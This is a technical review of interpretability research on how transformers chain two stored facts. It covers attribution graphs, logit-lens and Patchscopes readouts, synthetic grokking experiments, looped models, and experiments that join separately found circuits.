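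Finishing the first step in too late a layer can't fully explain why models fail at two-step questions, because adding filler tokens also helps. Filler tokens give the model more positions to work in but don't add layers, so the longest possible chain of operations stays the same.

The newest models may have fewer of these limits. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reported that GPT-6 Astra answered every question correctly on a lookup task with up to ten hops, without writing out its reasoning, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. Looking up facts may be easier than recalling them. In Greenblatt's tests, Opus 4.5 answered more than 75% of four-hop questions correctly when the prompt repeated the question along with tables of the relevant facts.

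Astra's design might also help it answer two-step questions. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses a report in The Information that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers more than once. If the model identifies the bridge entity too late in the first pass to look up the next fact, it could still do so in the second.

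### Reading the bridge entity and changing it

Accuracy doesn't show how a model found an answer, so researchers look for the bridge entity in its activity. One way is to use a tool that converts the activity at some layer into words. If the result is "Texas", the activity contains information about Texas, but the model may not be using it. The word "Dallas" probably activates a representation of Texas in any sentence, including "The population of Dallas is", where the state doesn't matter. A failure to find "Texas" is also inconclusive, because the model may represent the state in a form that the tool can't decode.

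Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information. Suppressing the activity for Texas could make "Austin" less likely simply by disrupting the model, so replacing it with the activity for California is a better test.

### The path through Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths then activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also has a path from Dallas to "Austin" that skips Texas, so the model seems to use two-step reasoning and a direct association together.

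The researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in the original model, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the features for Texas and for saying "Austin", but had little effect on those for naming a capital. The model then answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and for saying "Austin", but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. The state and the request for its capital therefore seem to be separate inputs to the last step, as composition requires.

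Next, the researchers ran the same question about Oakland and found California features where the Dallas graph had Texas features. When they went back to the Dallas question, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that weren't US states, but the researchers had to activate those features more strongly. They suggest that such places fit less naturally into a circuit that normally takes a state.

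The swap is strong evidence that the model can use the state to find the capital, because a memorised sentence about Dallas couldn't produce "Sacramento". But the swap doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes to the normal answer, since a strong signal for California might override the shortcut.

The California features came from another two-hop question, so the experiment leaves open whether the model uses the same circuit to find the capital when someone asks directly for the capital of Texas. Researchers could test this more directly by inserting California features from a one-hop question, such as "The capital of California is", into the question about Dallas. They could also check whether ablating the features that turn a state into its capital impairs the model's answers to both kinds of question equally.

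### The same question in Gemma 2

Franco and colleagues applied ACC++, their method for tracing attention signals, to the same prompt in Gemma-2 2B, which also answers "Austin". In the trace, the model first recognises Dallas as a city. It then links "state" to "containing" and "containing" to "Dallas", and another head brings information about "capital" to the last word, "is". The MLP block in layer 17 adds a signal there that directs head 18.5 toward geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" from that position to the end of the prompt, where later components reinforce it.

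Their account doesn't include Texas as a step. The information about Austin is already at the word "Dallas" when head 18.5 attends to it, so what matters is how it got there. The model could have worked out the state and then the capital at that position, because the words "the capital of the state containing" come before "Dallas", or it could have gone directly from Dallas to Austin.

The trace doesn't show whether Gemma takes the middle step, because it stops at MLP blocks, where we would expect the model to recall that Dallas is in Texas. The descriptions of the signals are also uncertain, since only 31% of the Gemma signals tested on the Mary and John task had a description that passed the researchers' statistical test. A better test would be to replace Texas with California in the activity at "Dallas" before layer 18. If head 18.5 then moved "Sacramento" to the end, Gemma would also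 be using the state.

### When models skip the middle value

A model may compute the middle value for some questions and not for others. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the middle value in the three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer directly into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. They scored the middle value by the reciprocal of its best rank, so a value whose best rank was fourth scored 0.25. They included only questions for which the model got every fact and the final answer right.

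A clear middle step appeared in only some tasks. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite usually appeared before the Spanish word. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared. Across all the examples, 82% of the scores were either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the middle value was usually either clear or nearly absent. Even similar tasks could leave different patterns, such as adding 10 to a number and doubling the result versus adding 100 and doubling.

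Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the model skips the middle value, *f*(*x*), when the whole task corresponds to a simple shift between vectors. Each token has one vector as an input and another as an output. For each task, they looked for a single shift that would move the input vector of *x* close to the output vector of *g*(*f*(*x*)). Signs of a middle value were weaker on tasks where such a shift worked better (*r*² = 0.65). Results were similar in four other models.

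This correlation rests on only 12 tasks, because the model answered too few questions correctly on the other six. It was also weaker with a different tool for decoding the activity, where *r*² fell to 0.30. And since the logit lens detects only the first token of each value, it would miss a director whom the model represents in some other way.

The researchers also tested whether the middle values they found affected the answer. For example, they took the model's activity from a question that asked for the opposite of "philosophical" in German, at the point where the middle value, "practical", was clearest. They then patched that activity into a question that asked for the opposite of "bogus" in Spanish. If the activity carries the middle value, the model should become more likely to answer with the Spanish word for "practical".

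On these translation tasks, the patch lowered the original answer's score by an average of 0.95 but raised the predicted new answer's score by only 0.20. The score of the German answer to the other question rose by 0.24, so the activity probably also carried information about the target language or the finished answer. The effects were generally weaker where the logit lens had found no clear middle value. This supports the readouts, but it is much weaker evidence of composition than the Dallas swap, which changed the model's answer to the predicted one.

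Computing the middle value was only weakly related to accuracy. The middle value was also readable in many of the examples the model got wrong, so a model can represent it and still fail to use it correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect composition to help more with new combinations of functions, but they didn't test this.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If a model works through a chain one step at a time, the bridge entity should appear in earlier layers than the final answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions with two to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. They used Patchscopes, which inserts a model's activity into a second prompt and has the model describe it. The second prompt contains descriptions such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", followed by a placeholder. If they patch activity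 from one layer of the Dallas question into the placeholder and the model writes about Texas, they count Texas as readable at that layer.

When Llama answered two-hop questions, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the position of the entity that the question starts from. The final answer became readable later, as expected, at layer 10.1 and at the last token. In four-hop questions, the order reversed, with the final answer appearing at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Activity in layer 4 can't depend on something that the model first computes in layer 5, so if both readings are accurate, this early answer didn't come from working through the chain.

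The researchers also counted individual questions in Llama for which both the first bridge entity and the final answer were readable.

| Hops | Questions | Answer readable before the first bridge entity | Answer readable before it or at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 80.2% |

Even in two-hop questions, the final answer often appeared before the bridge entity, although not on average. In GPT-J, by contrast, the final answer appeared after the first bridge entity on average for every number of hops.

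These readings are least reliable in early layers, which is where the reversal occurs. Liu and colleagues note that activity from early layers can produce random descriptions, which may happen to mention a common answer such as a country. They recorded the earliest layer at which an entity appeared across three attempts, so one accidental mention could make an answer seem to arrive early. When they kept only the most relevant 10% of descriptions, the four-hop reversal in Llama remained, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the filter. Counting how often the answer to a different question appears in the same layers would be a useful control.

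Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible final answers, and that attention heads in later layers extract the one that fits. They describe the probability of the right answer as a sum over different routes:

P(answer) ≈ P(stepwise) × P(every step succeeds) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct) + other routes

This would explain why direct recall matters more in longer chains. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all the steps succeed 64% of the time in a two-hop question but only 41% in a four-hop one. The formula is a simplification, because a model can use both routes at once. In the Dallas graph, the path through Texas and the shortcut both contribute to the answer.

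To test whether the early signals affect the final answer, the researchers replaced activity at one position and layer with activity from a run in which they had added noise to the starting entity, then measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early activity at the last few tokens mattered more than activity at the starting entity, and its effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama, it mattered much less than activity at the starting entity, even though the early answers were clearest in that model. Most of Llama's early answers may therefore have been readable without having much influence on its final output.

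The reversal is good evidence that models don't always work through a chain in order, layer by layer. It doesn't conflict with the Dallas swap, which shows that one model can use the bridge entity to answer a two-hop question. Neither GPT-J nor Llama 3 8B is large or recent, so the balance between stepwise and direct recall may differ in current models.

The two accounts also differ on why models fail when they know every fact. Biran and colleagues attribute these failures to the bridge entity arriving too late. Liu and colleagues found that later entities in the chain were less readable in early layers when the model failed, and suggest that it didn't recall enough of the relevant facts. Back-patching should help under either explanation, because it could supply the bridge entity or the missing facts earlier. A more selective experiment would copy back only the part of the activity that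 represents the bridge entity. If this corrected as many answers as copying everything, the problem would probably be timing.

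## Why steps learned separately do not always combine

Pretrained models often get a two-hop question wrong even when they can answer questions about each of the two facts separately. The cause is hard to find because nobody knows exactly which facts were in the training data, or whether they appeared together. Researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts, so they know everything the training data contains.

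### The standard experiment

Most of these studies follow the design of Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, then gave each entity 20 random relations to other entities, which makes 40,000 single facts. Two facts that share a bridge entity *b* form a two-hop question:

(*h*, *r*₁) → *b* and (*b*, *r*₂) → *t*, so (*h*, *r*₁, *r*₂) → *t*

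In the Dallas question, *r*₁ is "state", *r*₂ is "capital" and *b* is Texas. In the experiment, every entity and relation is a meaningless token, so the names provide no clues.

The researchers train the model on each fact by itself and on two-hop questions built from a random 95% of the facts, called the linked facts. The model sees the other 5%, the isolated facts, only by themselves. The researchers then test it on new pairings of linked facts and on pairings of isolated facts.

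Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model with 7.2 two-hop questions for every linked fact. After about 14,000 steps, it answered more than 99% of the training questions correctly but had never scored above 9.2% on new pairings of linked facts. They kept training for about 50 times as long, and its score on the new pairings approached 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The model made no progress on pairings of isolated facts, even after two million steps.

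The delay depended on the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new pairings before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio made no difference. Larger models learned in fewer steps but still failed on isolated facts.

### Why the second fact has to be in later layers

Wang and colleagues used patching and the logit lens to trace how the trained model answers. Up to layer 5, it looks up the first fact and stores the bridge entity at the position of *r*₁. The layers above combine the bridge entity with *r*₂ to look up the second fact.

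The second lookup has to come after the first, in upper layers that have their own weights, so those layers need their own copy of every fact the model uses as a second step. Training rewards the model for storing that copy only if the fact appears as a second step in a training question. If a fact appears only in isolation, the model can recall it in the lower layers but not in the upper ones.

Storage may also explain the delay. To memorise everything, the model would have to store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. Storing each single fact twice and combining them as needed would take only 80,000 items. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model memorises first and then slowly moves to the solution that needs less storage, partly because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Consistent with this, stronger weight decay shortened the delay.

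The researchers also trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, for example to say which of two people is younger. The model can look up both ages in parallel in its lower layers and compare them higher up, so no fact needs a second copy. After long training, it also answered comparison questions about facts it had learned in isolation. The failure on two-hop questions therefore does not come from a general inability to reason about such facts.

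### First steps and second steps

If the depth explanation is right, an isolated fact should work as a first step but not as a second. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* with questions that pair an isolated fact with a linked one. Their model first learned to combine linked facts. Much later, it also learned to answer questions that began with an isolated fact, but it never succeeded when the second fact was isolated.

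They then removed some linked facts from the second step of every training question but kept them in the first step. The model failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second step, and its other answers were unaffected. Training therefore has to include a fact in the step where the model will need it, even if the fact already appears in the other step of two-hop questions.

Ye and colleagues also found that while the model was still only memorising, well before it could use the bridge entity, they could decode the right one from layer 5 for 92% of linked facts. Likewise, decoding a bridge entity from a pretrained model does not show that the model can use it.

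### What the upper layers learn

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeats the mixed tests and examines both steps more closely. It also finds that the transition between the steps happens at layer 5, and treats that layer's activity at the position of *r*₁ as the model's representation of the bridge entity.

If the model has a single representation of Texas, it shouldn't matter which fact led to it. The researchers tested this by replacing the bridge representation in a two-hop question with one from a different single fact that ends at the same entity. In the earlier example, this would mean replacing the "Texas" that came from Dallas with the "Texas" that came from Houston. Early in training, the swap usually made the model lose the right answer. The model first began to keep the right answer when the new representation came from a linked fact, just as it learned to combine linked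 facts in new ways. Swaps from isolated facts began to work later, when the model learned to use those facts as first steps.

The second step is different because of how the model learns a single fact. When the input is (*b*, *r*₂) alone, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to find the answer themselves, starting from the bridge representation.

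In one experiment, blocking *r*₂ from attending to the entity in layers 6 to 8 had only a minor effect on single facts. On two-hop questions, blocking its attention to the bridge entity's position in the same layers cut accuracy to nearly zero. Training on an isolated fact therefore gives the upper layers almost no practice at looking it up.

### Retraining and looping

One remedy is to give the upper layers that practice directly. After normal training, the researchers fed the layer-5 representations of entities and relations into layer 6 and trained the layers above to produce the answers to isolated facts. This substantially improved accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact, even though the training data still included no two-hop questions containing one. The improvement is strong evidence for the diagnosis, but the remedy adds another stage of training.

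The other remedy is a looped model, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. A fact that the model learns in the lower half is then automatically present in the upper half. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights allowed their model to combine isolated facts, though it learned to do so slowly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* gives results for each kind of question:

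| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | Linked | About 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Linked | Over 80% | 97% |
| Linked | Isolated | Near 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near 0% | 84% |

(The paper's appendix gives lower figures for the looped model when the first fact is isolated, about 80% with a linked second fact and 60% with an isolated one.)

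Sharing weights also changes how the model represents the bridge entity. The entity's layer-5 representation had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with its layer-1 representation when it appeared as an ordinary input, compared with roughly zero in the standard model. The upper half therefore receives the bridge entity in nearly the form that the lower half learned to handle.

The researchers also tried to get the same effect without sharing weights, by training the upper half on single facts given as ordinary input vectors. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was isolated, but fell to about 6% when only the first was. Training the two halves separately on the single facts raised the 6% figure to just 25%. So putting the facts in both halves isn't enough, because the first half's output also has to be in a form the second half can use.

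Looping worked less well on real facts. The researchers trained looped models from scratch on a densely connected part of Wikidata. Models with a GPT-style design scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were, while those with a Llama-style design scored 74% and 62%. The paper gives no Wikidata scores for standard models, so it is unclear how much looping contributed to these results.

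Looped models can also have trouble with facts they learn later. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new single facts to weight-sharing models that already combined isolated facts. The models could use a new fact as a first step almost immediately, but they failed when they needed one as a second step, even though they had recovered the right bridge entity. This suggests that storage is not the only problem, because sharing weights should have prevented a storage failure.

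In another experiment, He and colleagues added training questions that used the isolated facts only as second steps. The model then did well on the held-out questions, although the logit lens no longer found the right bridge entity in its middle layers. The model also failed to combine new facts with old ones. The logit lens might have missed a bridge entity in an unfamiliar form, but the failure on new facts suggests that this model had learned something narrower than two-step lookup. High accuracy on held-out combinations therefore does not prove composition, even when researchers control all the training data.

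### The identity bridge

Another way to match the two steps is to change the training data. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models on single facts without any two-hop questions. They used separate sets of subjects *e*₁, bridge entities *e*₂ and answers *e*₃, connected by two functions:

*g*₁(*e*₁, *r*₁) = *e*₂

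*g*₂(*e*₂, *r*₂) = *e*₃

The two-hop questions, which they kept for testing, ask for *g*₂(*g*₁(*e*₁, *r*₁), *r*₂).

In these data, a bridge entity is always an output in the first kind of fact and an input in the second. The model can get every fact right even if its representations of Texas as an answer and as an input are unrelated. When Lin and colleagues replaced the bridge entity in a second-step fact with the model's activity from the end of a first-step fact, the model could not produce the answer.

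Their solution, the identity bridge, adds one training example for each bridge entity, with *e*₂ as both the input and the correct output. Models trained with these examples answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly when there was one first-step relation. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of these relations rose to nine, in GPT-2 and in models with Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma designs. When the researchers removed or mislabelled some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the proportion they left intact.

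It would be natural to conclude that the identity bridge joins the two steps, but Lin and colleagues found that it mostly creates a shortcut. They showed this in a simplified one-layer model that adds up a score from each input token:

score(*t*) = *W*(*e*₁, *t*) + *W*(*r*₁, *t*) + *W*(*r*₂, *t*)

Here *W*(*x*, *t*) is how strongly input *x* favours output *t*. Suppose subject *a* leads to bridge entity *b*, which leads to answer *c*.

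1. The identity example and the second fact both start from *b*, so *b* comes to favour both *b* and *c*.
2. The first fact requires *a* to favour *b*.
3. Gradient descent tends to find solutions in which inputs share patterns of scores. The scores for *a* therefore take on part of the pattern for *b*, including its preference for *c*.
4. In the two-hop question, *r*₂ favours answers over bridge entities, so *c* wins.

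Lin and colleagues proved that, for one first-step relation and enough entities, the solution favoured by gradient descent gets every two-hop question right with the identity bridge and every one wrong without it. The proofs rely on a technical assumption that rules out some other solutions.

The simplified model learns a direct association between *a* and *c* without computing *b*, like the path from Dallas to "Austin" that skips Texas. This probably explains why adding relations lowers accuracy. If a subject leads to nine answers through nine relations, an association between the subject and its answers can't identify the right one. GPT-2's accuracy fell along with the simplified model's, and its output scores had a similar structure, so it probably relies on the same shortcut.

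GPT-2 did much better on the harder versions when the researchers trained it with smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay. In these models, accuracy rose as the activity for a subject and first relation moved closer to the activity for the bridge entity, which looks more like two steps that fit together. However, much of the evidence for this alignment comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances. Repeating the insertion test on these models would show whether the second step can use the output of the first.

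### Applying a function to new inputs

All these models have to recall facts from their weights. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) instead studies a task in which the prompt contains everything the model needs, and traces how a small transformer solves it at the level of attention heads. The model has two layers that process the prompt and two that generate the answer, and each layer has eight heads.

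A prompt might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and give "pink blue pink" as the output for "B S D". The model has to work out from this example what the function S does and apply it to "A S B". S outputs the colour of the third symbol, then the first, then the third again, so the answer is "blue red blue". On 2,000 prompts with new combinations of colours and functions, the model answered 94% correctly.

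The circuit solves the problem by tracking positions:

1. Heads link each colour in the example's output to the symbol it came from. This turns "pink blue pink" into "third, first, third".
2. Other heads link each colour to its symbol's position in the question, so that red is now first and blue is third.
3. As the model writes the answer, one head reads the positions from the example in order. An output head attends to the colour that now has the matching position and copies it.

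To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information for the two symbols in the question. The output head's attention moved from the right colour to the other one, as predicted, and the model's accuracy fell to 76%. Shuffling the positions at random did not produce the same shift. The model still got most answers right after the swap because other heads have overlapping roles.

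The researchers could not decode from the model's activity which function a prompt used, so the circuit seems to use one general procedure for all the functions rather than representing each one separately. This is a clear case of one circuit handling new combinations. They found a similar circuit in a second model, which had more layers and handled functions with up to five inputs.

The procedure is also rigid, since moving the function symbol from the middle to the front ("S A B") reduced accuracy to chance. Because the prompt contains every rule, the model never has to find a stored fact in a later layer, the step at which models trained on single facts fail. Tang and colleagues therefore show that a transformer can apply a rule to new inputs, but not that it can chain facts from memory.

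### From small models to large ones

The small models show that a standard transformer can have a compositionality gap even after long training and with perfect knowledge of both facts, because it never practised using one of them as a second step. This fits the earlier finding that pretrained models could combine an invented fact with a natural one but not with another invented fact. A natural fact has probably appeared as a second step somewhere in the pretraining text, whereas a newly taught one hasn't. If this is the reason, a pretrained model should be able to use a new fact as a first step much more easily than as a second.

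Lin and colleagues looked for signs of their mechanism in pretrained models. OLMo 2, an open language model, could reliably repeat the names of bridge entities, so ordinary pretraining may already provide something like an identity bridge. They also fine-tuned several models on single facts and gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". For the two-hop questions that a model had learned to answer, the author's birthplace became a more likely completion. They interpret this as a direct association between the novel and the city. But "was born in" applies to people, so the model might have inferred the author from the title and then composed the two facts as usual.

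The small models can't show how often a large model fails for these reasons. They are trained on random facts, while real facts have patterns that make some answers easier to guess. Their training data also contain far more two-hop questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports that models need more than about 5.4 two-hop questions per single fact to generalise, but one standard dataset of real questions provides only about 0.5. Pretrained models still answer many two-hop questions, so they may learn from other kinds of text how to combine facts, or they may use more shortcuts.

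Large models also have many more layers, and could store the same fact at several depths. To test this, researchers could insert a representation of Texas at successive layers of a pretrained model and see where the model stops producing "Austin". If the model could still recall common facts at later layers than rare ones, that would be good evidence that the depth explanation applies to large models too.

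## Joining separately found circuits

So far, composition has meant chaining two facts or functions inside the model. Some researchers also use the word for an intervention on the model, in which they find the circuits for two simple tasks separately, join them, and test whether the combined circuit can do a task that neither could do alone. If this worked reliably, researchers could explain or build more complex abilities from a small set of circuits they already understand.

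### What a union can show

The simplest way to join two circuits is to take their union, which contains every part in either circuit. Suppose a model has ten parts. The circuit for reversing a string consists of parts 1 to 4, and the circuit for shifting it (moving the first letter to the end) consists of parts 3 to 6. Their union is parts 1 to 6. To test it, a researcher leaves those six parts running and ablates the other four.

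Now suppose the union can also swap the first and last letters, which neither circuit can do. The union may have this ability because it contains more of the model's parts, and not because the model swaps letters by combining reversing and shifting. For example, swapping might need parts 2, 5 and 6. The reversing circuit lacks two of these and the shifting circuit lacks one, so only the union has all three. Adding parts to any circuit makes it more like the intact model, which can swap letters.

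A union also doesn't specify the order of the steps. Reversing "ABCD" and then shifting it gives "CBAD", while shifting first gives "ADCB". Both procedures have the same union, so the union can't show which step comes first or whether one step uses the other's result. Even a union that performs both original tasks may contain only two mechanisms side by side, like the circuits that Rai and colleagues found on mixed prompts. The intact model may not use the union, since very different circuits can work for the same task, as Chen and colleagues found.

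Researchers can check for the effect of size by adding the same number of random parts to one circuit or joining it to an unrelated circuit of the same size. To show that two circuits work together, they would also have to change the first circuit's result inside the union and see whether the final answer changes to match.

### Ten string-editing circuits

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested unions of circuits in a model with 58 million parameters that edits strings of symbols. Its encoder reads the whole input, and its decoder writes the output while attending to the encoder's results. They trained the model on about 83,000 examples of ten operations and combinations of them.

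| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | A B C D | D C B A |
| Swap | A B C D | D B C A |
| Shift | A B C D | B C D A |
| Append | A B, C D | A B C D |
| Prepend | A B, C D | C D A B |
| Remove first | A B, C D | C D |
| Remove second | A B, C D | A B |

The input also names the operation. The trained model was right at least 94% of the time on the six operations that take one string, and 83% to nearly 100% of the time on the four that take two.

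For each operation, the researchers then searched for a mask, which assigns 1 to everything in the circuit and 0 to everything else. Their units are the individual numbers in the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, so they are much finer than whole components. The mask *m* sets each number as follows:

new value = *m* × normal value + (1 − *m*) × average value

During the search, *m* can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Training adjusts it to keep the output close to the intact model's, penalizes every number the circuit keeps, and gradually pushes each *m* towards 0 or 1. The average value comes only from prompts for the operation in question.

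The search seems fairly reliable. It found the same prepend circuit in five runs with different random seeds, and it recovered every neuron in small transformers that the researchers had compiled from programs. But ablating to zero instead of the average gave noticeably different circuits.

The size of a circuit also depends on the penalty. The copy circuit kept 13% of the numbers and had a faithfulness of 0.94, where 1 means its output matches the intact model's. A weaker penalty raised faithfulness to 0.999, but the circuit then kept 30% of the numbers.

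### Copying inside other operations

The copy circuit is the smallest of the ten, and most of it lies inside the other circuits. Several of those circuits can also copy. The repeat circuit copied strings correctly 90% of the time and the echo circuit 83% of the time, compared with 16% for the shift circuit and 0% for the reverse circuit.

The copy circuit, however, can't do the other tasks. On swap prompts its faithfulness was 0.64 over the whole output, but only 0.01 at the positions where swapping and copying give different symbols. It kept copying instead of swapping. We would expect this if operations such as repeat and echo use copying and add something to it.

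Size could explain some of this asymmetry. Larger circuits may be better at other tasks because they leave more of the model running. The prepend circuit, the largest, keeps 39% of the numbers and did well on all four two-string operations. The remove-first circuit is larger than the remove-second circuit and could do the remove-second task, but the remove-second circuit could not do the remove-first task.

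Overlap again predicted transfer poorly. Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, by 0.36 to 0.42, but did worse on other tasks than circuits that overlapped less.

### What the unions gained and lost

Mondorf and colleagues then joined pairs of circuits and tested each union on all six one-string operations. Some unions could do tasks that neither circuit could do well alone.

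| Circuits joined | Task | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Swap and repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| Swap and repeat | Shift | 7% | 1% | 31% |
| Reverse and echo | Swap | 1% | 8% | 27% |

(The paper's text gives the last figure as 31%.)

The first result, on echo, is the most striking. Echo outputs the string followed by its last symbol. The repeat circuit can already output the string, and the reverse circuit starts from the last symbol, so the union might combine these two abilities. But the researchers didn't test what each circuit contributes to the final symbol.

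Some unions also lost abilities that one of their circuits had. The repeat circuit was right 86% of the time on its own task, but its union with the swap circuit scored 0% there. Joining the reverse and echo circuits cut accuracy on echo from 93% to 6%. Other unions scored between their two circuits. On reverse, for example, the swap circuit scored 27%, the reverse circuit 96% and their union 45%.

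Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding a second circuit shifts the first circuit's activity towards that of the second, and that the result may resemble the activity for some other task the model can do. The intact model already performs echo almost perfectly. On this account, the union of repeat and reverse happens to restore that ability rather than constructing echo from the two operations.

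The losses show that leaving more parts running doesn't always help, so size alone can't explain the whole pattern, but it could still explain the gains. If two circuits each keep 20% of the numbers and have an overlap of 0.3, their union keeps about 31%, roughly 1.5 times as many as either circuit alone. The study has no control that enlarges a circuit by the same amount with random additions. It would also be useful to measure how much of the echo circuit is in the union of repeat and reverse, and compare that with unions that can't echo.

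The choice of average values may also matter. Every value outside the union is set to its average on the first circuit's task. When the researchers joined swap and repeat, they therefore fixed the rest of the model at values typical of swapping, which could have kept the repeat circuit from working. Running the repeat circuit alone with the averages from swap prompts would test this. If its accuracy also fell to zero, the parts that the swap circuit added would have little to do with the drop in accuracy.

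### Thirty-nine circuits in a speech model

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) joined many more circuits, but in a speech model. They used HuBERT, a transformer that processes recorded sound, to identify the phonemes (single speech sounds) in recordings of English syllables. They found 39 circuits, one for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit detects only whether its own phoneme is present.

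They found the circuits with DiscoGP, a method that Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. It trains masks over individual weights and over the connections between components. The training aims for a circuit that can do the task with everything else set to zero, while the rest of the model can only guess. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, DiscoGP found a circuit that always chose the right name using about 2% of the weights and 2% of the connections. A circuit that ACDC found by patching scored 52% on the same test, about the same as guessing.

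Plain unions worked badly for the phoneme circuits. For pairs of vowels, each union did substantially worse than its two circuits run separately, even though it contained both in full. Wei and colleagues give two reasons. Some circuits keep only 2–3% of the weights while others keep 15–20%, so the denser circuit dominates the union. A weight that one circuit needs can also interfere with another circuit.

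To balance the circuits, the researchers multiply each one's contribution to a weight matrix by a scale factor:

scale factor = geometric mean of the circuits' densities / this circuit's density

If two circuits keep 2% and 18% of a matrix, the geometric mean is √(2% × 18%) = 6%, so the sparse circuit's contribution is multiplied by 3 and the dense circuit's by one third.

To limit interference, the algorithm works through the model one matrix or set of connections at a time. It merges the circuits there only if every phoneme detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed phonemes and false alarms, stays within 0.02 of its original value. Otherwise, each circuit keeps its own version of that matrix or set of connections.

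The method merges circuits first in pairs, then in fours, and so on. If a later merge fails at some matrix, the smaller groups that already share that matrix continue to do so. In choosing among the 15 vowels, the merged circuits had an accuracy of 81.8%, compared with 82.3% for the separate circuits and 77.9% when the researchers added one vowel at a time.

The final system transcribes whole syllables. The merged vowel and consonant circuits each output a phoneme, another circuit determines which comes first, and a fixed template puts them in that order. The system was 64.8% accurate. Guessing would almost never succeed, since 15 vowels and 24 consonants in either order allow up to 720 syllables.

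None of the 39 circuits can transcribe a syllable alone, and the merging algorithm never checked performance on syllables. The system can transcribe them because the researchers designed a step, outside the circuits, that combines the phonemes. The same system scored 66.0% with the circuits left separate, so merging didn't create this ability.

The experiment does show that many circuits can share parts without losing much accuracy. Some phonemes shared a version of 99.5% of the matrices and sets of connections, and all phonemes shared a version of 30.3%. This doesn't mean that HuBERT shares those parts, because the algorithm chose what to merge. The scale factors also change the model's weights, so the merged system is no longer strictly a subset of the original model. Merging random masks with the same densities would show how much sharing the phoneme detectors can tolerate regardless of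 which parts they share.

### A union for two-step arithmetic

Researchers can also compare the parts of a union with those of a circuit found directly on the harder task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, did this for two-step problems such as "(61 − 45) × 45 =". They used EAP-IG to find one circuit for addition and subtraction, another for multiplication and division, and a third for the two-step problems. They then ranked the connections between components by attribution score and counted how many of the top ones matched.

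| Circuits compared | Shared in top 100 | Shared in top 500 | Shared in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union and two-step circuit | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

Both sides of each comparison have the same number of connections, so the union doesn't score higher just because it is larger. But it still has an advantage, because it can draw its top connections from two circuits, while the controls compare single circuits. The addition circuit alone might match the two-step circuit almost as well. Fairer controls would compare the two-step circuit with each arithmetic circuit alone, and with a union that includes an unrelated circuit.

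The connections that don't match may be the most important ones for composition. To solve the example, a model that works in steps has to pass the result of the subtraction, 16, to the part that multiplies. Neither simple task requires that connection, so it might be missing from the union. More than half of the top 1,000 connections in the two-step circuit were not among the union's top 1,000, and some of them could carry that result.

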